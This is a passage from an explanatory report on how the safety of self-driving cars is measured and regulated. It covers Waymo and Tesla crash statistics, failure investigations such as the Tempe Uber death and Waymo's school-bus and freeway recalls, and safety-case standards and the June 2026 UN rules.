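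The comparison also has to count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would appear twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

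Where the cars drive matters too. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8

If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, people driving in the same places would have

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8

A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles is 43% worse than the first figure and 17% better than the second. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment using small map areas. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

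Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes where they deploy is just as large.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for asking whether Waymo has reduced injuries on these streets. The comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, and nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

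### Insurance claims and an outside check

Insurance claims offer a measure that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo cites two studies that the reinsurance company Swiss Re carried out with it. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. When the researchers compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Newer cars have better safety equipment, so this result makes it unlikely that Waymo's advantage comes mainly from its modern vehicles.

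A more independent analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes to the police. A company's raw crash count includes scrapes that police data mostly leave out, so comparing the two makes its cars look far more dangerous than they are.

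Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

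The institute chose its own method but still relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. It could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers when measured by injuries on the city streets where they operate. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a Bloomberg article aimed at enthusiasts in the press and industry, the journalist David Zipper (2026) argued that nobody yet knew whether autonomous vehicles were safer than people. He is right about deaths, and about companies that don't publish their mileage.

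### Tesla's figures

Tesla's headline comparison is harder to interpret. In 2026 the company reported that cars using its FSD (Supervised) software drove 5.3 million miles per major collision, about eight times the 660,000 miles it gave for the average American driver, according to Electrek, a news site about electric cars.

The two numbers count different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or a similar restraint deploys. For the American average, it uses a federal estimate of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing. Many cars need towing even though no airbag has gone off, so the human figure includes milder crashes. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla's method had inflated its advantage about threefold. Dividing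 the claimed eightfold advantage by three leaves a factor of about 2.7.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) raised further objections to an earlier version of the figures. The average American car is over 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new Tesla has. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Tesla also gives no figures for deaths.

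A fairer test is to compare Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard the company prepared for European regulators, does this for each type of road. Cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking.

Separating the road types matters because customers did 63% of their FSD driving on highways in 2025, compared with 46% of their manual driving. Tesla's earlier figures for the average American driver, which Koopman quotes, were one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, a system exactly as safe as a person on every road would still have 17% fewer collisions per mile, because more of its driving is on highways.

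Even on the same type of road, drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they are not causal estimates.

Tesla's figures also measure the software and a supervising driver together. When the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the miles are counted as collision-free. A low crash rate may therefore mean that the software rarely makes dangerous mistakes, or that drivers usually catch them. In the second case, crashes would increase if Tesla let customers stop supervising.

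Tesla's robotaxis could provide better evidence, but they have driven much less than Waymo's. Electrek counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin through February 2026 and put the rate at about four times the human average. This comparison may be unfair to Tesla, since the 14 could include minor contacts. If 22% of them were serious enough to report to the police, as in the institute's sample, there would have been about three, or 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06 in the cities the institute studied. The share may be higher for Tesla, because in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some of the most minor incidents. Three crashes in 800,000 miles are compatible with any true rate from about 0.8 to 11 per million, so the sample is too small to show whether the robotaxis are better or worse than people.

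### Roads, harms and software outside the record

Waymo's results apply to the streets and conditions in which its cars have driven. None of the five areas in its analysis gets much snow. The analysis also excludes freeway miles because Waymo has driven too few of them. Crashes at freeway speeds differ from those on city streets.

The calculations also assume that crashes happen independently. This is roughly true of human drivers, since one person misjudging a flooded road doesn't make others do the same. But thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so they could all make the same mistake. A fault that appears only in rare conditions could cause no crashes for years and then several in a day. Waymo's narrow intervals don't account for this possibility.

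Some harms never enter the crash statistics. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a Verge article on the mirror site thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). Companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government. Waymo's comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed by stopping suddenly. The human data also exclude uninvolved vehicles, so the comparison is consistent, but it would not show if robotaxis contributed to more of these crashes than human drivers do.

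The record also includes miles driven by software that Waymo has since replaced. Waymo combines the miles from all versions because separating them would leave too few miles per version for a precise estimate. Suppose a new version doubled the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 12 million miles, the old rate would produce about 8 crashes and the new one 16, which is about enough of a difference to tell the two rates apart. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could detect the change within weeks. If the new version instead doubled the rate of serious injuries and deaths, the same test would take about 730 million miles, nearly three times as many as Waymo had driven in total.

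Engineers who make a small change to readable code can sometimes argue that the driving record from before the change still applies. They have less reason to assume this after retraining a large network.

### Simulation and staged release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, objected that the RAND calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a car without taking precautions, so the useful question is how much the miles add to the confidence people already had in its safety.

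Suppose a new car is either five times as safe as the average, with 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles, or twice as dangerous, with 2.2. It then drives 100 million miles without a death. The safe car would do this 80% of the time and the dangerous one 11%. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be 88% confident that the car is safe. Someone who was already 90% confident that it was safe should now be over 98% confident, but someone who was only 10% confident should now be 45% confident. How confident someone should be after the drive therefore depends heavily on the evidence from before the car was on the road.

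Simulation can supply some of that evidence because engineers can repeat a rare situation as often as they like. They estimate the crash rate by multiplying how often each situation occurs by how often it ends in a crash, and adding up the results:

crash rate = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Multiplying the number of times a situation occurs per mile by the share of simulated runs that end in a crash gives an estimated crash rate for that situation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of 10,000 simulated runs. The estimated rate is then one crash per 50 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about a billion miles on real roads to have 20 such crashes.

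The estimate is accurate only if both the assumed rates and the simulation are accurate. If it assumes that pedestrians step out once every 100,000 miles, but they really do so once every 20,000, the true rate is five times as high. The simulated sensors have to show glare and rain as real ones would, and simulated people have to react realistically when the car brakes or swerves. The estimate also leaves out the risk from any situation that nobody thought to include, however dangerous.

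Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes that kill people in Chandler. But the sample contains only situations in which people crashed, so it can't reveal situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't, such as Pomerleau's bridge.

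Engineers can test a simulator by using it to predict events they haven't yet seen. They might estimate the rate of hard braking or minor crashes in a new city, then compare it with what happens when the cars arrive. If such predictions are repeatedly right, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator about similar but rarer events. Agreement with the recordings used to build it is much weaker evidence. Waymo uses its crash record to check its methods for approving software, but good overall results don't show that each simulated crash rate was right. Its simulator is also built on the same model as its driving software, so the two may share mistakes.

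Tests with trained drivers on public roads are more realistic but cover less. Tesla reports over 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. By the 3/r rule, this shows only that the rate of such collisions is below about 3.8 per million miles. That limit is more than twice the rate of major collisions that Tesla gives for the average American driver. The engineers at the wheel could also intervene to prevent collisions.

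In a staged release, a company puts new software in a few cars, or starts in one city, and expands if the results are good. If a faulty version caused 10 injury crashes per million miles, a 300,000-mile trial would produce about three, and the company could withdraw the software before the whole fleet was at risk. A fault that causes one death per 50 million miles would almost certainly go undetected in the same trial. Waymo expanded in stages, opening its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It gathered evidence about busy streets in each city before moving to the next, but no number of miles in those three cities could show how its cars would drive on snow.

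## Finding the cause after a failure

A crash rate measures how often a fleet fails, but engineers need to find out what caused a failure to prevent another. If they can't interpret the driving model, they have to work much as Pomerleau did after his van swerved at the bridge, by examining the model's inputs and outputs and then running experiments on it.

### From the recording to the repair

Suppose a driverless car passes between two traffic cones and enters a closed freeway lane. Its recording of sensor readings, speed and controls can show that it entered at 55 miles per hour and that its cameras had a clear view of the cones, but not how its software interpreted them.

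Engineers next look at any intermediate outputs the car saved. A list of detected objects can show whether the software missed the cones or went wrong at a later stage, but not why.

The engineers can then replay the recording through the same version of the software. If the software chooses the same path again, they can study the failure as often as they like. If it doesn't, the failure may have depended on something the recording left out, such as the exact timing of the computations. A replay is accurate only until the software makes a different choice. If it brakes where the real car drove on, the recorded images no longer match what the cameras would have recorded, and a simulator has to generate the images from that point on.

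Changing one element of the scene at a time can identify causes without anyone examining the network's internals. If the car stays out of the lane when engineers narrow the gap between the cones, the gap contributed to the failure. A change that makes no difference is harder to interpret. Suppose the software enters a closed lane if the gap is wide or if another vehicle has just driven through, and both were true that night. The car would still enter the lane if engineers removed only one of these conditions, so they might wrongly rule out both. Testing combinations would reveal the mistake, but a scene with ten elements has 1,023 combinations, including 45 pairs.

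Finally, engineers retrain the model on more examples of closed lanes and run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles the scenes the old one did. The 3/n rule for miles without a death also applies to these tests. If the new version passes all 300 randomly chosen variations of the closure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such variations, but they learn little about other kinds of closure. Passing doesn't confirm their explanation of the failure either, because retraining can change weights throughout the network and may have removed the fault for some other reason.

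### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system was modular and saved its intermediate outputs. The company gave investigators the data and a playback of the last seconds, which they used to build a timeline.

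| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
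| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong labels did so much harm because the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its label changed. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software repeatedly treated her as stationary while she was walking. Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was crossing, whatever the label.

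Other rules made things worse. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking because Uber was worried about false alarms. If it still couldn't prevent the crash within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

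A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took t = 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. At v = 20 metres per second (45 mph), the stopping distance was

vt − 5t³/6 + (v − 5t²/2)² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 + 16 = 42 metres

The car was about 50 metres away when its software first classified the woman as a bicycle, and it could have stopped within its own limits if the software had predicted her path then. The software didn't predict her path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car had about 22 metres left.

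The timeline doesn't show why the software kept changing its classification. Investigators could still identify the design faults, because people had written the rules for making a prediction from an uncertain label and for braking based on that prediction. Uber could also correct those rules directly. Its software now keeps an object's history when the label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and no longer waits a second before braking.

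Volvo and Uber each used simulation to find out what would have prevented the crash. Volvo, which made the car, tested its emergency braking system, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements, Volvo's system avoided her, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which would have been enough. Uber's engineers also knew this crash well by then, so the rerun is a weak test of how the software would handle a new one.

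According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat failed to watch the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked the video of what they were doing.

### The same crash with one network

If a single network had been driving, investigators would still have had the camera images, the car's speed and its steering and braking commands. They might also have had a reconstruction of the scene, if engineers had trained the network to produce one and the car had saved it. But they would have had no record of changing labels that fed into the braking decision.

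Investigators could have tested whether the network braked for the same woman without a bicycle, or in daylight, to learn whether the bicycle or the darkness had contributed to the failure. But they could not have found a rule that discarded her earlier positions for Uber's engineers to fix. The engineers would have had to retrain the network on more people pushing bicycles at night and then test the result.

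A single network might also have avoided this fault, since it doesn't have to classify an object as "vehicle" or "bicycle" before it can brake. Separate stages make it easier to find the faults that arise between them, but they also cause some of those faults.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after the media reported that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Georgia.

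*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives a specific cause for its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses. Waymo's software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on to clear the path. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and by 17 November the company had updated every affected car. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus over keeping out of its way.

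The explanation is plausible and precise enough for engineers to test, for example by replaying the incidents with the old prediction method. The filing doesn't include test results. It also describes an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo could probably find this interaction only because it had separate outputs to examine.

Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district had reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and then another on 1 December. Some of the cars involved in the November violations may still have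 had the old software, but by December none did.

At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car had stopped correctly and requested the right information, so retraining its driving model would not have prevented this violation.

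In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and the agency wants to determine what caused them. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), though a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

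These figures don't prove that the fix was useless, since it may have removed one cause and left others in place. The faulty software was on the road for about eight weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the new inquiry. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in those eight weeks and 60 in the next 36 weeks of school. The rate would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.7, even though most incidents came after the fix. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

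### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways until it could identify the causes, and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo's explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is less precise than the one for school buses. Waymo writes that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. With the first fault, a car enters a lane that its software has recognised as closed. A list of detected objects should help to tell the two faults apart, but the software could detect every cone and still fail to recognise that together they closed a lane. Waymo may not know which fault applied to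 which car, or it may know and have chosen not to publish it.

The remedy covered both possibilities. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and increased the help available from remote staff. According to the filing, its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, though *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives late July.

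The remedy did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

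On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. The order will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide the same day, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

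The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with the record. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, as seven had in May, and one would expect this from cars running the same software. But the public evidence doesn't show whether the old fault survived the June update or the autumn closures exposed a new one.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo said its cars may enter them in unusual circumstances. The company was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It had responded similarly to the April flood. Such restrictions work even if nobody understands the fault, as long as the company can recognise the dangerous places in advance.

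The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, too recently for anyone to know whether the fix will last.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA has also opened investigations into Tesla's FSD. The first, in October 2024, followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later the agency opened another, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after 58 reports of cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on, for example by running red lights. By December 2025 it had found about 80 such cases. It demanded that Tesla disclose how many cars had the software and how often drivers used it, and hand over related complaints, crash reports and lawsuits.

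This information can show whether violations cluster in certain places, conditions or software versions, but not why the network drove through a particular red light. To find out why, Tesla's engineers would have to replay the scene, check whether the network's extra outputs included the light, and see what happened when they changed the light's colour or position.

The driver's role makes the cause of a failure harder to determine. NHTSA wanted to know whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to react, when the car did something unexpected. If a driver had ten seconds to stop the car but was looking at a phone, the failure resembles the one in Tempe. But even an attentive driver might have reacted too late if the car moved off from a red light without warning.

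### The label that Google removed

Companies that run search engines and feeds can often fix a fault without finding its cause, because they lose little by switching a feature off. In 2015 the Google Photos app, which lets people search their own pictures by subject, labelled a photograph of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and blocked the label. When Wired tested the app with thousands of animal pictures in 2018, searches for many other animals worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing. The app still couldn't find gorillas when The New York Times tested it in 2023.

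One plausible explanation for the mistake is that the training data contained too few photographs of Black people. Blocking the label reliably prevented the same insult, but it neither tested that explanation nor changed what the model had learned. Waymo's freeway pause works in the same way, but a robotaxi company can't avoid construction zones for eight years.

### Specification, supervision and candour

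Opacity was not the main problem in several of these cases. Uber's engineers had specified the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions, and anyone who read the code could have questioned it. The operator in Tempe and the remote assistant in Michigan were there to catch the software's mistakes, and an interpretable network would not have made either of them more attentive. Opacity is more likely to have contributed to the repeated freeway incidents, because Waymo identified a fault, retested its software and still had similar failures within months, although incomplete tests could be to blame there too.

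The case of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was mainly about the company's candour. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. It hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found from the car's records that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

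Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but they didn't mention it when they met regulators. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show it, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

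## Rules for self-driving cars: safety cases, permits and recalls

After the Cruise crash, regulators depended on the company to tell them what its car had done. They depend on companies even more before a crash, when they want to know how a car would behave in situations it hasn't encountered. Neither regulators nor the company's engineers can find this out by reading the driving model. The rules for self-driving cars therefore mostly cover things outside the model, such as the company's procedures, test evidence and duty to repair faults.

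### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards (WP.29) approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. It approved two related texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 treaty, most of which approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 treaty, including the United States.

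Neither text has much legal force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to governments on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the members of its treaty object. Members of the 1998 treaty should start adopting some or all of the other text into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. The United States voted in favour, but that vote didn't change American law.

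UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of audited procedures for finding, controlling and monitoring risks throughout the product's life. It must show that its tests, including any simulations, are credible and that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The argument and evidence that the risk is acceptable are called a safety case. The car must record safety data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting on its cars once they are on the road.

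A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The general standard is that the system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, objected that the draft gave no way to measure this. The draft also required manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many were enough. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, for example by comparing its system with data on human drivers, so two companies could meet it by different measures.

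One annex of the draft includes a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. The draft would also require manufacturers to report crashes after which someone needs medical attention or a vehicle needs towing. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single "bright-line" measure of performance.

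One absolute requirement was that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable. Compliance is also impossible to demonstrate before sale, because even a long run without a collision only puts an upper limit on the collision rate.

NHTSA's outline of the draft has six parts, and none of them is about explaining the software's decisions. End-to-end AI is on the UN's list of work for the next phase.

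### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a company claims that its car yields to pedestrians at crossings. This is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims and collect evidence for each. If the car approaches at 12 metres per second, takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs

12 × 0.5 + 12² / (2 × 4) = 6 + 18 = 24 metres

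to stop. The engineers decide that the software must detect pedestrians from 30 metres away, which leaves a margin of 6 metres.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects anyone on or beside a crossing from 30 metres | Recorded crossings in which people have marked every pedestrian | The recordings may include few wheelchair users or little heavy rain |
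| It predicts who is about to cross | Predictions compared with what pedestrians did next | Pedestrians may act differently around a driverless car |
| It chooses a path that stops before the crossing | Simulation and track tests | Simulated pedestrians may be too easy to detect |
| The brakes stop the car within 18 metres | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | Tyres wear out |
| The company notices failures and corrects them | An audit of its procedures | Nobody may report a near miss |

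The claim about the brakes is the easiest to support. If a car can stop within 18 metres from 12 metres per second on a wet road, engineers have good reason, based on physics, to expect a shorter distance from 10 metres per second. They can't reason this way about a learned detector. A model that detects an adult from 30 metres away may miss a child at 25 metres, or an adult carrying a large box.

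Engineers test pedestrian detection on a sample of recordings. If the software finds every pedestrian in 3,000 randomly chosen recordings, the 3/n rule lets them be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each meet pedestrians at 25 crossings a day would have 100,000 encounters a day, so the test result is compatible with almost 100 daily misses. Most would not cause a collision, because the software checks each scene again many times a second. But to show with the same confidence that the fleet has less than one miss a day, the company would need 300,000 recordings without a miss, all from conditions similar to those on the streets where the cars drive.

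A backup check helps only if it can succeed when the first check fails. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and an independent backup misses 1 in 100, both will miss about 1 in 100,000. But if the backup relies on the detector's list of objects, it can't respond to a pedestrian missing from that list, so the combined miss rate stays at 1 in 1,000. A reviewer can find this weakness by checking where the backup gets its information, without examining any weights.

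Engineers can also test whether a detector relies on shortcuts. For example, a detector trained mainly on people at painted crossings might depend on the stripes. If it still finds the pedestrians after engineers erase the stripes from the recordings, it is much less likely to depend on them. Engineers can only test for shortcuts they have thought of, so the safety case could still miss others.

### What the technical standards add

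Several published standards help companies build such an argument. The oldest of those in common use, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Waymo's flooded car is another example, because it detected the water and still drove on. Engineers using ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous, then reduce the known dangers and search for unknown ones.

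ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to components that learn from data. To support the crossing claim, engineers would have to define what the detector must achieve, show that its training data cover the relevant people and conditions, and watch for new errors after release.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, sets out how to argue that one learned component is safe. It has six stages:

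1. Describe the component's role in the whole system.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Justify the choice of data.
4. Train the model and justify the design decisions.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Show that it still works when installed in the vehicle.

Each stage produces part of the safety case. In the crossing example, the 30-metre requirement comes from the second stage and the 3,000 recordings belong to the fifth.

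UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many topics that a company should address, which makes omissions easier to spot. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving, but it requires an independent assessment and indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim were no longer true. For the crossing claim, one indicator might be how often cars brake hard near crossings. If the software began to detect pedestrians later than before, hard braking could become more common before a car hit anyone.

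The European Commission presented research on such indicators in October 2026, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the estimated time to a collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. This means a random crash would look more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time by the first measure and 83% by the second. The records came from human drivers, so the indicators may work less well for software that makes different mistakes.

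Engineers can follow all these standards even when nobody can interpret the model. Following them makes it harder to overlook a known type of problem, but doesn't guarantee that the model learned the rule the engineers intended.

### Japan's concerns and the Dutch proposal

A single network is harder to fit into a safety case, because it may not produce a list of pedestrians that engineers can test separately. Extra outputs like Tesla's are weaker evidence, so developers must rely more on tests of the car's final behaviour.

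In October 2026 Japan presented the UN working group on automated driving with a plan for dealing with end-to-end systems. Japan acknowledged that these systems can respond flexibly and rely less on detailed maps. But it was concerned that people can see little of how the systems reach decisions, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, and then consider amendments. It did not propose specific requirements.

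Reproducibility is the problem companies can do the most about, by saving everything they need to replay a failure exactly. A reliable replay also helps engineers find causes, but it is less useful for explaining how the network reached its decision. For that, engineers would need better explanation methods.

The Netherlands made a different proposal the same month, for an "AI management system". This would be a set of company procedures, audited by authorities, for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring cars in use. According to the Dutch presentation, companies would then not need special AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. The system would complement existing rules on safety, cybersecurity and software updates, so it would not replace the safety case.

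Authorities already audit company procedures in other areas, and they could do the same for any type of model. But good procedures don't guarantee a good model. An auditor of Pomerleau's project could have confirmed that he kept records of his training images and measured the steering error, without noticing that the network was learning to follow the grass. The audit would have helped only if the auditor had also asked whether the training roads included bridges and guardrails.

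The International Transport Forum recommended in 2025 that AI in automated vehicles remain explainable, which by ISO's definition means that a system can express the main factors behind its results. The Dutch proposal contains no such condition, and Japan's plan leaves open whether there should be one.

A rule requiring explanations would also need to require a test of whether they match how the system made its decision. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the decision stated in a driving model's text sometimes barely changed its path, so such text could mislead a regulator who accepted it as an explanation. It would be more useful to require companies to replay a failure and show which changes to the scene would have altered the car's decision.

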